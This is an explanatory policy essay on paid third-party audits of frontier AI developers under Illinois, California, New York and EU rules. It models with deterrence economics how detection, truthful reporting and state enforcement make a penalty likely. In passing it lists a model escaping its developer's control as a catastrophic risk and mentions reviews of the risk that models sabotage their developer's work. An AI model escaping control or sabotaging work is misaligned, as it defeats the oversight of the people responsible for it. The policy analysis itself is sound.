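# Private verifiers and thin public enforcement: when paid audits make frontier AI developers comply

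## What is delegated and what stays with the state

A private verifier is a non-government organisation that a company pays to check whether it follows certain rules. Accounting firms do this for financial statements, and testing laboratories do it for electrical goods. Legislators are now applying the arrangement to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. California and New York were the first American states to put safety and reporting duties on these companies. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, and went further by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

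A private auditor can inspect a developer and report its findings, but it cannot impose fines. That power stays with public bodies, which often have few staff and little experience with AI. Whether a paid audit changes what a developer does therefore depends on which tasks the state delegates and how well it performs the ones it keeps.

### Frontier developers and their frameworks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heavier duties, including the audit, fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outside auditing of these companies should work, instead defines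 a frontier system as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition follows the risk more closely, though a count of operations is probably easier to apply in court.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including which dangerous abilities it tests for, what result would call for stronger protection, and who in the company decides. Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Frameworks began as voluntary promises. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first in September 2023, and by May 2025 twelve companies had one. In California,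 a large developer that breaks its own framework now risks a civil penalty. The same will apply in Illinois from January 1, 2028, when the duty to have and follow a framework takes effect there.

How much that threat means depends on how a developer's commitments are worded. Microsoft commits in its framework to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, and an outsider with access to dated test records could check whether it did. Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, by contrast, the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards, so it complies whether or not it consults anyone. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments that name the conditions under which the company must consult someone.

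Companies' safety frameworks are often loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, such as pausing development. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and they measure what companies have written down, so a company with a low score may still be doing careful work that it hasn't published. But auditors need definite commitments to judge whether a company has kept them, so the low scores are a bad sign for audits.

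A developer can change even a definite commitment it has made. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its framework, and the October 2024 entry includes a review of the first year. The company had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after its self-imposed three-month interval ended. It judged the risk minimal, explained that the extra days had made for better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months. That may well have been sensible, but the company that missed the deadline was also the one that extended it. The Illinois law requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but doesn't require it to get anyone's consent.

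It can even be unclear which document binds a developer. Anthropic describes its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary and the goals in its accompanying safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". It addresses statutory definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, in separate compliance frameworks. An auditor working under a statute may therefore be reading a different document from the one the public knows.

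### Four public tasks

Enforcing a rule involves four tasks: setting the rule, detecting possible violations, judging whether they are violations, and punishing those that are. A city that regulates its restaurants generally does all four itself. The council writes the hygiene code, an inspector visits the kitchens, an official or a court hears disputed cases, and the city collects the fines. If the city instead required every restaurant to hire a private firm to inspect its hygiene once a year, it would delegate detection and keep the other three tasks.

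Most schemes for AI follow this pattern. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to carry out the examinations, while public authorities set minimum requirements, accredit or supervise the auditors, and act against negligent or misleading audits. They take the model from financial auditing. They favor it partly because governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand the newest systems, and partly because a government that regulated AI, punished its makers and performed every inspection would hold a great deal of power over one industry.

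In Illinois, the auditor examines the developer's conduct and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describing any material deviations. This is a judgment of a kind, but no penalty follows from it directly. Only the state's Attorney General may sue, and the state can recover a penalty for breaking the framework only through such a lawsuit. The state also keeps some role in detection, because developers must report serious safety incidents to it.

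The AI laws differ from the restaurant case in who sets the rules. The legislature lists ten subjects that a framework has to cover, including how the developer defines its danger thresholds and how it secures unreleased models against theft. It leaves the content to the developer, so the company under inspection writes the detailed rules. Some proposals would give that job to the verifiers instead. Under the best-known, regulatory markets, licensed private bodies would write the detailed rules and compete for developers' business. More modest schemes rely on independent verification organisations, or IVOs, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes as assessors that can certify models against specific claims or requirements. An IVO may have some say in what the requirements mean in practice, even where it did not write them.

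The state remains responsible for punishment in all of these arrangements, but a verifier can also hurt a company without going to court by withholding a certificate. The company may then lose customers or insurance cover, provided that customers or insurers care about the certificate.

### What the verifier is asked

The word "audit" covers at least three different questions about a frontier developer, and the answers can come apart.

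Homewood and colleagues use the term "compliance review" for an examination of whether a developer followed its own framework. The reviewer compares the developer's conduct with the framework's text. For example, if the developer promised a test every six months, the reviewer checks whether the records contain those tests.

A reviewer can also conduct an adequacy review, which assesses whether a developer that fully followed its framework would keep risks to an acceptable level. This requires criteria from outside the company, such as the 65 that Stelling and colleagues used.

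A client may instead want to know whether a particular model is safe. Someone then has to test the model, for instance by trying to get it to help make a chemical weapon or by attacking the safeguards meant to prevent this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute both do this kind of work.

An audit that checks only compliance would pass a developer that follows a weak framework to the letter and releases a dangerous model, but fault one that misses a deadline by three days with a harmless model. The mandatory audit in Illinois mainly checks compliance. It also assesses the developer's internal controls, but the law requires only that a framework describe how the developer sets its thresholds, so an auditor can object to a missing description far more easily than to a lax threshold. Stelling and colleagues noticed the same limit in voluntary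 commitments. The version of Anthropic's framework that they scored provided for regular outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In the 2026 version, Anthropic also plans for outside reviewers to examine its Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. This brings reviewers much closer to judging whether the models are safe.

The questions also need different people to answer them. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates generating facts from analysing evidence. A team that attacks a model's safeguards generates facts. METR was analysing evidence, most of it from Anthropic, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Buck doubts that one organisation should do both and finds it strange that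 proposals like that of Brundage and colleagues combine them. Brundage and colleagues would presumably reply that risk arises from models, computing hardware and company decisions in combination, so examining each part separately can miss it. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, but they support opposite conclusions about whether to divide the work between organisations.

Homewood and colleagues compared possible reviewers and rated the Big Four accounting firms high on experience of compliance reviews but low on knowledge of AI. They rated specialist evaluation firms the opposite way, so their more ambitious options pair an accounting firm with AI specialists. Audits can also accomplish little if the legislature picks the wrong question for them to answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology points to a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears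 to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### Why public enforcement is thin

Public enforcement is thin when the responsible body cannot or does not often inspect and punish. Thin enforcement has four common causes, which need different remedies.

The simplest problem is that an agency has too few staff to read the reports it receives. Money helps, and Illinois raises it by charging each large frontier developer a share of what the responsible agency spends on administering the law. Private auditors also help, because they do the reading and interviewing that agency staff would otherwise have to do.

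A shortage of expertise is harder to fix with a budget. The Illinois agency is the state's emergency management and homeland security office, and hiring more emergency planners would not make it better at judging a test for dangerous capabilities. Governments can build this knowledge. Brundage and colleagues note that British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then corrected, but they think most governments will find it difficult to do so at scale. The obvious alternative is to hire private experts, but they are also in limited supply. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, called the third-party ecosystem "relatively nascent", with few organisations in it.

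The Illinois agency's powers are limited by statute. The agency can itself impose penalties of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one, but it cannot fine a developer for violating the developer's own framework. The copy of the audit report it receives may be redacted to protect trade secrets or security. More auditors would not change these limits; the legislature would have to amend the statute.

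Enforcement also depends on the attorney general's willingness to sue. An attorney general with ample staff, good advisers and every necessary power may still prefer not to sue a major employer, or may have more urgent cases. In Illinois nobody else can step in, because the law gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. Allowing such suits would be one remedy. Publishing audit findings is a milder one that at least makes inaction visible, and Illinois requires developers to publish a summary and a redacted report.

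Private verification makes up for the state's lack of staff and expertise. If the main problem is that the state lacks the power or will to punish, better detection mostly uncovers more violations that go unpunished.

### From a missed assessment to a fine

Suppose a large developer has promised in its framework to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities every six months. A product launch is approaching, the testing team is busy, and the developer skips a round. Under the Illinois rules, whose audit duty begins in 2028, four things have to happen before the developer pays a fine.

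An audit has to take place, which happens with probability *a*. This probability should be high if the law requires a yearly audit, but under a voluntary scheme the developer may never commission one.

The auditor then has to find the gap, which happens with chance *d*. A skipped round of tests is among the easiest violations to find, provided the auditor asks for the records. Poorly executed tests are harder to find. In the same 2024 review in which Anthropic reported its three-day delay, it disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Checking the test dates would not have revealed this. A reviewer would have needed to know how such tests work and to see how the company had run them.

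Next, the auditor has to report the gap truthfully, which happens with probability *r*. Illinois forbids developers to make payment depend on the audit's results, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year therefore has a reason to describe a skipped round as a scheduling matter rather than a material deviation. Homewood and colleagues warn that wanting to keep a large client can make an auditor's reviews too favourable, although an auditor also has a reputation to protect.

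Finally, the state has to act, which happens with probability *s*. Someone in the agency or the Attorney General's office has to read the report and see that the omission matters. The Attorney General then has to decide to sue, and win. The penalty for a first violation can then reach $1 million.

Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened, so multiplying the four gives *p*, the probability that the violation ends in a penalty. If any of them is close to zero, so is *p*. The state may also learn of the skipped tests without an audit, through a report from an employee who works on these risks, whom the law protects from retaliation. Such a report bypasses the verifier, but it too leads to a fine only if the Attorney General sues.

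## The deterrence calculation

A developer that expects to get away with most violations may still comply if the penalty is large enough. How large it has to be depends on the probability *p* and on what the developer would gain by breaking the rule.

### Becker's model

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person breaks the law when doing so offers more expected utility than any other use of their time and money. On this account, offenders need no special psychology, only costs and benefits that favour the offence. Becker had tax evasion and white-collar crime in mind as well as robbery, so the model can reasonably be applied to a company.

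In symbols, the expected utility of an offence is

*p* × U(Y − f) + (1 − *p*) × U(Y),

where Y is the offender's income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, and U measures how much the offender values a given income. Suppose that a developer cares only about its average profit, so that losing $1 million for certain is exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million. Economists call this risk neutrality, and it lets us drop U and count in dollars. Let *g* be what the developer gains from a violation compared with complying, and *F* the total cost of a penalty. A violation then brings in *g* − *p* × *F* on average, and the developer has reason to comply when

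*p* × *F* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *F* ≥ *g* / *p*.

Suppose a developer skips a round of tests before a launch, and the earlier release is worth $10 million to it. If a penalty were certain, $10 million would be enough to remove the incentive. If only one such violation in ten led to a penalty, the penalty would have to be $100 million. *F* covers everything the sanction costs the developer, including legal fees and any order to hand over the profit, and *g* covers saved staff time as well as early revenue.

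In their survey *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set the fine by dividing the harm from a violation, rather than the offender's gain, by the probability of a sanction. A fine of that size makes the offender pay for the harm on average, so a risk-neutral offender breaks the rule only when the gain is greater than the harm. This makes sense for a delivery driver who double-parks in an emergency. It's harder to apply to a skipped safety test, because nobody can estimate the expected harm well. A legislature that simply wants developers to follow their frameworks needs a penalty of at least *g* / *p*, and a larger one if it wants a margin for error.

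### The four links in numbers

The probability *p* is the product *a* × *d* × *r* × *s*, where each factor is the chance of one step from audit to sanction. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin breaks down the chance of criminal punishment in the same way, into the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction after arrest, and so on.

Nobody has measured these chances for frontier developers, so the numbers here are only illustrative. An audit takes place every year (*a* = 1), and the auditor finds half of all violations (*d* = 0.5). Because it wants to keep the client, the auditor truthfully reports only three in ten of the violations it finds (*r* = 0.3), and the state acts on one report in five (*s* = 0.2). Multiplying these gives *p* = 0.03, so the penalty must be about 33 times the gain, or $333 million for a violation worth $10 million. If better rules for auditors raise *r* to 0.9,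 *p* rises to 0.09 and the multiple falls to about 11, which still requires a penalty of $111 million.

| Case | *a* | *d* | *r* | *s* | *p* | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 33 × *g* |
| More truthful reports | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 11 × *g* |
| More action by the state | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 11 × *g* |
| Perfect auditing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 × *g* |
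| Perfect auditing, no action by the state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No penalty is enough |

Tripling *s* deters as much as tripling *r*, but an increase of a fixed number of percentage points raises *p* most when it applies to the lowest of the four chances. From the starting point, ten more points on *s* add 0.015 to *p*, while ten more on *d* add only 0.006. The lowest chance also caps *p*, so if the state acts on one report in five, the penalty has to be at least five times the gain, however good the auditors are.

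With *s* = 0, better auditing adds nothing to the threat of a penalty. It could still deter a developer, who may lose customers over a damaging report even if nobody sues. That loss depends on the audit, the finding and the report, but not on *s*.

The example also assumes that each link can change without affecting the others. Suppose auditors report three times as many violations, but the Attorney General's office has only enough lawyers to handle as many cases as before. Then *s* falls from 0.2 to about 0.07, and *p* returns to 0.03. But a thorough audit report might raise *s* by leaving the lawyers with much less work to do. We can't tell from the formula which effect is larger, but it suggests that a state planning to improve audits should consider what its own office will do with the reports.

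False accusations also weaken deterrence, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, because they make compliance less attractive. If a developer that follows its framework has a chance *e* of paying the penalty anyway, the condition becomes (*p* − *e*) × *F* ≥ *g*. With *p* = 0.03 and *e* = 0.01, the penalty must be at least 50 times the gain instead of 33 times. So a rule that pushes auditors to report every doubtful matter could raise *r* and still deter less than expected.

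### Why a high fine can't always replace a low probability

If only the product of *p* and *F* matters, raising the fine seems cheaper for the state than catching more offenders, since enforcement requires inspectors, lawyers and judges, while changing a statute costs almost nothing. Becker concluded that, with risk-neutral offenders and costless fines, society does best to lower the probability *p* almost to zero and raise the fine *F* to match. This approach would suit a government with few inspectors, but it faces several obstacles.

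Statutes limit deterrence by capping fines. Illinois caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. If the chance of being fined is 3% (*p* = 0.03), the expected penalty is $30,000, so the fine alone would deter only violations worth less than that to the developer.

Even without a cap, nobody can pay more than they have. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed people who could cause more harm than their assets would cover. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since they lose everything either way. Likewise, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it will never pay more than $100 million. Dari Mattiacci (2003) notes that a legal cap on liability creates the same kind of threshold as limited assets.

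For a developer that can pay at most *W*, the compliance condition becomes *p* × *W* ≥ *g*, however large the fine. At *p* = 0.03, no fine can deter a violation worth more than 3% of what the developer can pay. The richest developers could easily pay current fines, so for them the legal cap is the tighter limit. Limited assets matter more for a young company whose survival depends on one release, and for any company facing claims after a catastrophe.

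Shavell also found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than the required care. Suppose that Shavell's utility could cause a $2 billion accident, and that $1.5 million of safety work would cut the chance of one from 2% to 1%. The work would save society $20 million on average. Under strict liability, it would save the utility only $1 million on average, because the utility can lose no more than its $100 million in assets, so the utility doesn't do it. Under negligence, the work would save the utility $2 million on average, because it would owe nothing for an accident if it had taken the required care. That is more than the work costs, so the utility does it. A law that penalises developers for breaking their frameworks resembles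 the negligence rule, since a developer that keeps to its framework owes nothing. The state can also enforce such a law before any accident happens.

Very high fines for small violations also leave no room for higher fines for serious ones. Suppose that skipping a test and hiding a dangerous test result both carry a $300 million penalty, and that each has a 3% chance of being sanctioned. The expected penalty is $9 million in both cases. A developer that stands to gain $10 million by skipping the test and $15 million by hiding the result will break the rules either way, and it will choose the worse violation. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this problem as one of marginal deterrence, meaning that penalties should rise with the seriousness of the violation so that people who break a rule anyway have a reason to do less damage. If the most serious violation already carries the highest penalty that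 the law or the developer's assets allow, the penalties for the others have to be lower.

Courts may also refuse to impose extreme punishments. Becker suggested that judges and juries become less willing to convict when the punishment is very high, and mentioned that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England had the death penalty for many lesser crimes but seldom carried it out. In terms of the four links, *s* falls as *F* rises. If a doubled fine halves the chance that the state brings and wins a case, it adds nothing to deterrence. Earlier in the process, an auditor might similarly hesitate to report a minor deviation that could cost its client $300 million.

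Becker raised another possible objection, that society may dislike treating similar offenders very differently. In the starting example, 97 of every 100 violators pay nothing and the other three pay at least 33 times what they gained. Some legislators will find that unfair even if it works, and it would seem even more unfair if one of the three turned out to be innocent.

### Certainty against severity

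The formula gives equal weight to the chance of a penalty and its size, but in most research on individual offenders, the chance matters more. Tyler (2024) concludes from the literature that the likelihood of punishment shapes behavior most, followed by its speed and then its severity. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less evidence that it responds to harsher sentences.

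Nagin puts the emphasis more exactly on the certainty of being caught. Several of the studies that Nagin finds most convincing examined sudden changes in expected punishment. In Florida, punishment becomes much harsher at 18, when offenders move from juvenile to adult courts, but Lee and McCrary found no clear drop in offending at that age. Hjalmarsson found that young American men put their chance of jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher once they counted as adults, but their own reports of their behavior gave no convincing evidence that this deterred them. The threat of a very long sentence did have some effect in California, where a third conviction under the state's "three strikes" law could mean 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok found that people with two convictions that counted toward the law had about 20% fewer later arrests than similar people with one,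 but they thought that the cost of such sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

The size of a penalty can still matter despite these results. In an experiment by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, people who owed court-ordered fines became much more likely to pay when they faced the imminent threat of even a short time in jail. Nagin concludes from this that a punishment has to be unpleasant enough to matter, but that each increase deters less than the one before. Most of the disappointing results come from adding years to sentences that were already long. A $1 million fine for a violation worth $10 million is small enough that raising it could make a real difference.

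A company may also not respond as these individuals did. In Becker's model, people who react more to the probability of punishment than to its size must be risk-seeking. Large companies are probably closer to risk-neutral, because their shareholders can spread their money over many firms, and for a risk-neutral company doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the probability. But individuals also fear being caught because of what their family and employer will think, which Nagin considers one reason certainty matters so much. A company with a reputation to lose has a similar reason to avoid being caught.

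The evidence on companies is weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of how laws, inspections, warnings and punishments affect offences committed on a company's behalf. Punitive sanctions tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. New or changed laws had a modest deterrent effect on firms, but only in studies that compared firms at a single point in time, which are poor at separating cause from effect. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections and agency resources, had a consistent effect on individuals but not on firms. The less rigorous studies tended to find larger effects.

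A later analysis of 58 studies by some of the same researchers, *What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), had more encouraging results. It found that regulatory policy was the only single approach with a significant deterrent effect on companies, though not in every type of study. Combining several approaches consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades reviews on their methods, has high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in this one, so the earlier, less encouraging result probably deserves more weight.

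Neither review really tests certainty against severity. More inspections raise the chance of detection, but they can also teach a company what the rules are. "Punitive sanctions" covers both how often an agency punishes and how hard. The claim that raising *p* works better on AI developers than raising *F* is therefore supported by good evidence from burglars and car thieves but little evidence from corporations.

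A state that takes a long time to win its cases in effect lowers *F*. Nagin observes that delaying a fine always pays, because the money can earn a return in the meantime. If a developer expects to earn 10% a year on its capital, a $100 million fine that it pays after five years of litigation costs it about $62 million in today's money.

### Where the model fits badly

A company responds to its own estimate of *p*, which may be far from the true value. A new law has no record of past cases, so a developer's lawyers can do little more than guess. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a blog article on the economics of crime, cites an argument by Durlauf and Nagin that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, so that a small increase in a very low perceived chance of detection can change behavior considerably. If that holds for executives, one well-publicised lawsuit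 might deter more than the formula predicts. A few years without a lawsuit could have the opposite effect.

The penalty also falls on the company, while a manager decides whether to skip a test. A manager who will receive a bonus for an on-time launch does not personally pay a $333 million penalty, and risks perhaps a job and some future pay. Polinsky and Shavell recognise that a company facing a large fine has good reason to discipline its employees, but it can't take more from an employee than the employee has. This is the judgment-proof problem again, inside the firm. *p* × *F* can therefore be well above *g* for the company while the violation remains attractive to the person who commits it.

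Some companies keep their promises even when breaking them would be profitable, because their staff believe in the safety work or their customers insist on it. Others break rules by accident, because someone forgot a deadline or misunderstood a requirement. In those cases the condition predicts the wrong behavior, and a larger fine may improve compliance less than a clear explanation of the rule. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend combining regular inspections with cooperation or education, because corporate offenders and offences vary too much for a single remedy. The calculation is most useful for developers that are tempted to break a rule, understand it and have time to think. It is unclear how many developers fit that description, but competition to release models first should make temptation fairly common.

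Developers can also amend their own frameworks, an option Becker's offenders lack. If promising fewer tests costs a company less than running the tests it has already promised, raising the penalty for violations gives it a reason to amend its framework. The state would then see fewer violations but no increase in testing.

Even full compliance prevents only the accidents that the framework's requirements can prevent, and no fine can make up for weak requirements. In Shavell's analysis of negligence, an injurer who takes the required care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so may take part in a risky activity more than it should. Likewise, a developer that fully follows its framework owes no penalty for the remaining risk, so the threat of a penalty gives it no reason to train fewer or less dangerous models.

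## Who verifies and who enforces under the frontier AI laws

Illinois is still the only American state that requires audits of frontier developers. Most other governments have not gone that far or are still debating whether to.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to follow a published safety framework, but neither requires an outsider to check that they do. Two other California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire them. Connecticut chose a pilot and Virginia chose a study. The European Union's AI Act is law, but signing the code of practice that fills in its details is voluntary. The remaining measures are proposals: a New York bill on verifiers, several federal bills and drafts, and California's Assure Act, which dates from December 2026.

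The table compares the main enacted regimes and the New York bill. The federal proposals are still changing, so they come later in the text.

| Regime | Status | Who must have an audit | Question | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | What the verifier may see | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Law, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with framework and transparency duties; internal controls | Developer | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Developer; state and public get a redacted copy |
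| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | Law | Nobody | None set | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, in stages until 2029 | Nobody | Model risks, or controls needed to comply with state law | Client | Client | Whatever the client agrees to | Client |
| New York S10373/A11636 | Bill | Large frontier developers | Compliance with framework; its clarity; redactions; public statements | Developer, from an accredited pool after 2028 | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Developer; state may inspect it in full; public gets a summary |
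| EU AI Act and code of practice | Law, with a voluntary code | Signatories with the riskiest models, with exceptions | Risks of the model | Company; the Commission may also appoint experts | Company, for evaluators it hires | Enough of the model to test it | Company, which reports to the EU's AI Office |

### Illinois

Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as long as neither has a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. No public body approves auditors beforehand, and the act contains no penalty for auditors who do poor work. If a developer hired a weak firm, the Attorney General would presumably have to argue that the developer had failed to obtain the required audit. That failure carries the same fines as breaking a framework.

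The enrolled text, the version the legislature passed, limits the audit to the section of the act that contains the duties to follow a framework, publish a report with each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the act. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside that section, so it is unclear whether an auditor who learned that a developer had reported an incident three weeks late would have to mention it. The gap may be small in practice, because a framework must also describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents.

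The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copies, or restrict note-taking. These rules protect information that rivals or foreign governments would like to steal, but they also make some violations harder to find. For example, an auditor might read in a test log that a round of testing ended on March 10, then two days later read in a memo that executives approved the model's release on March 8. Without notes, the auditor could easily miss the conflict. The act also refers only to "materials", so an auditor who wants to question staff or try out the model may have to negotiate for that.

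The report must give the reason for each deviation, name the people who did the audit, and disclose any conflicts of interest they had. The lead auditor signs it. The developer then has 30 days to publish the redacted version and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as the need for secrecy allows.

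The state has no clear right to see more. Officials can request the report, but the act entitles them only to the version "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to hold some, but nothing in the act obliges a developer to hand one over. The Attorney General could presumably obtain the full report during a lawsuit, but would have to decide whether to sue based on the redacted one. If the auditor found that a developer had skipped a test, and the developer blacked out the name of the model and the length of the delay, a lawyer would struggle to tell whether the case was worth bringing. An audit might therefore find and report a violation without making a sanction much more likely.

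A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. If the state agency finds that federal rules require equivalent audits and incident reports, it can designate those rules, and a developer may then follow them instead. Breaking the federal rules would still violate the Illinois act, so the state would keep its power to sue.

### California

The California Legislature gave the Attorney General the job of enforcing SB 53 through civil penalties. It addressed verification in a separate bill, which was much weaker by the time it became law.

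CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the bill's successive versions. In an early one, the Attorney General would have designated private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models as safe and withdraw the certificates of models that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version replaced this system with a state commission on AI standards. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written minimum standards for compliance with California law and more demanding ones based on emerging best practice. Auditors could then have used public standards to assess more than legal compliance.

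The final law contains neither the presumption nor the commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 9, 2026. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide what qualifies an auditor to become an independent verification organisation, or IVO. It must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking account of misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. The agency has to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives the state expertise it would struggle to hire, but it also lets AI companies' employees help decide who is fit to inspect the industry.

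Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and the law gives them little reason to. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court may count the audit in the developer's favour, but it need not conclude that the developer was careful. A critical report might also be disclosed in the same lawsuit, which further weakens the incentive to pay for an audit.

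An IVO may charge reasonable market rates to the companies it assesses, but its fee may not depend on the result. It must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its standards, methods, funding and governance. The law doesn't require it to report its findings about particular developers, so an IVO could find a serious violation without the state knowing.

AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct certain AI audits in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The auditor gives its report to the company it has audited, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct by auditors, and the agency can then investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors face no comparable enforcement under the Illinois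 act.

The legislature also weakened AB 1405's rules on independence. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It replaces the rule on past employment with a general ban on interests and relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. An auditor could therefore give a developer a favourable report and start negotiating for a job there within days, unless the agency's regulations or the auditor's own employer prevented it. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and their own licensing board investigates complaints about them.

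Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reports that Newsom pointed to recent AI incidents when signing the two laws. An article on the California State Senate's website describes them as infrastructure for a voluntary review system. The likelihood of an audit under these laws depends on whether customers, insurers or investors ask for one.

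### New York

MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* noted that the RAISE Act had also lost its audit requirement by the time it reached the governor's desk, just as California's working group on AI policy was recommending third-party audits.

S10373, a bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), would restore the requirement. Every year, a large developer would have to hire a verifier. The verifier would determine whether the developer complied with its framework, identify passages of the framework that are too vague to check, decide whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and compare the developer's statements about catastrophic risk with its own findings.

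These additions address weaknesses in the Illinois audit. A vague promise can pass that audit every year, whereas a New York verifier would have to point out that nobody can test it. The developer could still ignore the advice, but the state would have a record of it. Comparing the developer's statements with the findings would also help the Attorney General, who can sue developers for misleading statements as well as for violating their frameworks.

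Until the end of 2028, the developer could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From January 1, 2029, it could choose only state-accredited verifiers. The office that enforces the RAISE Act would accredit verifiers based on their technical and compliance expertise and how they handle conflicts of interest, and could revoke the accreditation. The office could also bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for some time after they leave. Because the developer would still choose and pay its verifier, the verifier would still have a reason to please it, but would risk losing its accreditation by doing so.

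The access rules resemble those in Illinois, except that the New York office would have to specify how much access a developer must give. An auditor who met resistance could then cite a regulation instead of arguing about what "reasonably necessary" means. The office would review its regulations every year to keep up with the market for verifiers and with research on catastrophic risk.

Under the New York bill, state officials could read the verifier's full, unredacted report, but only if they asked for it. Illinois officials automatically receive a redacted report. An overstretched office might never ask, so a rule that sent it the full report automatically would be safer. The New York bill would also require the verifier to publish a summary within 60 days, whereas in Illinois the developer publishes the summary and can choose what to emphasize.

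FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to committee on May 15. Lawmakers adjourned in the first week of June, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). An identical bill, A11636, reached the Assembly only on July 29 (New York State Assembly, 2026). New York's two-year legislative term ends with 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless lawmakers act before then.

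### The European Union

The European Union relies more on its own regulator. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the maker of a general-purpose AI model and evaluate the model. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and the company has no say in who they are.

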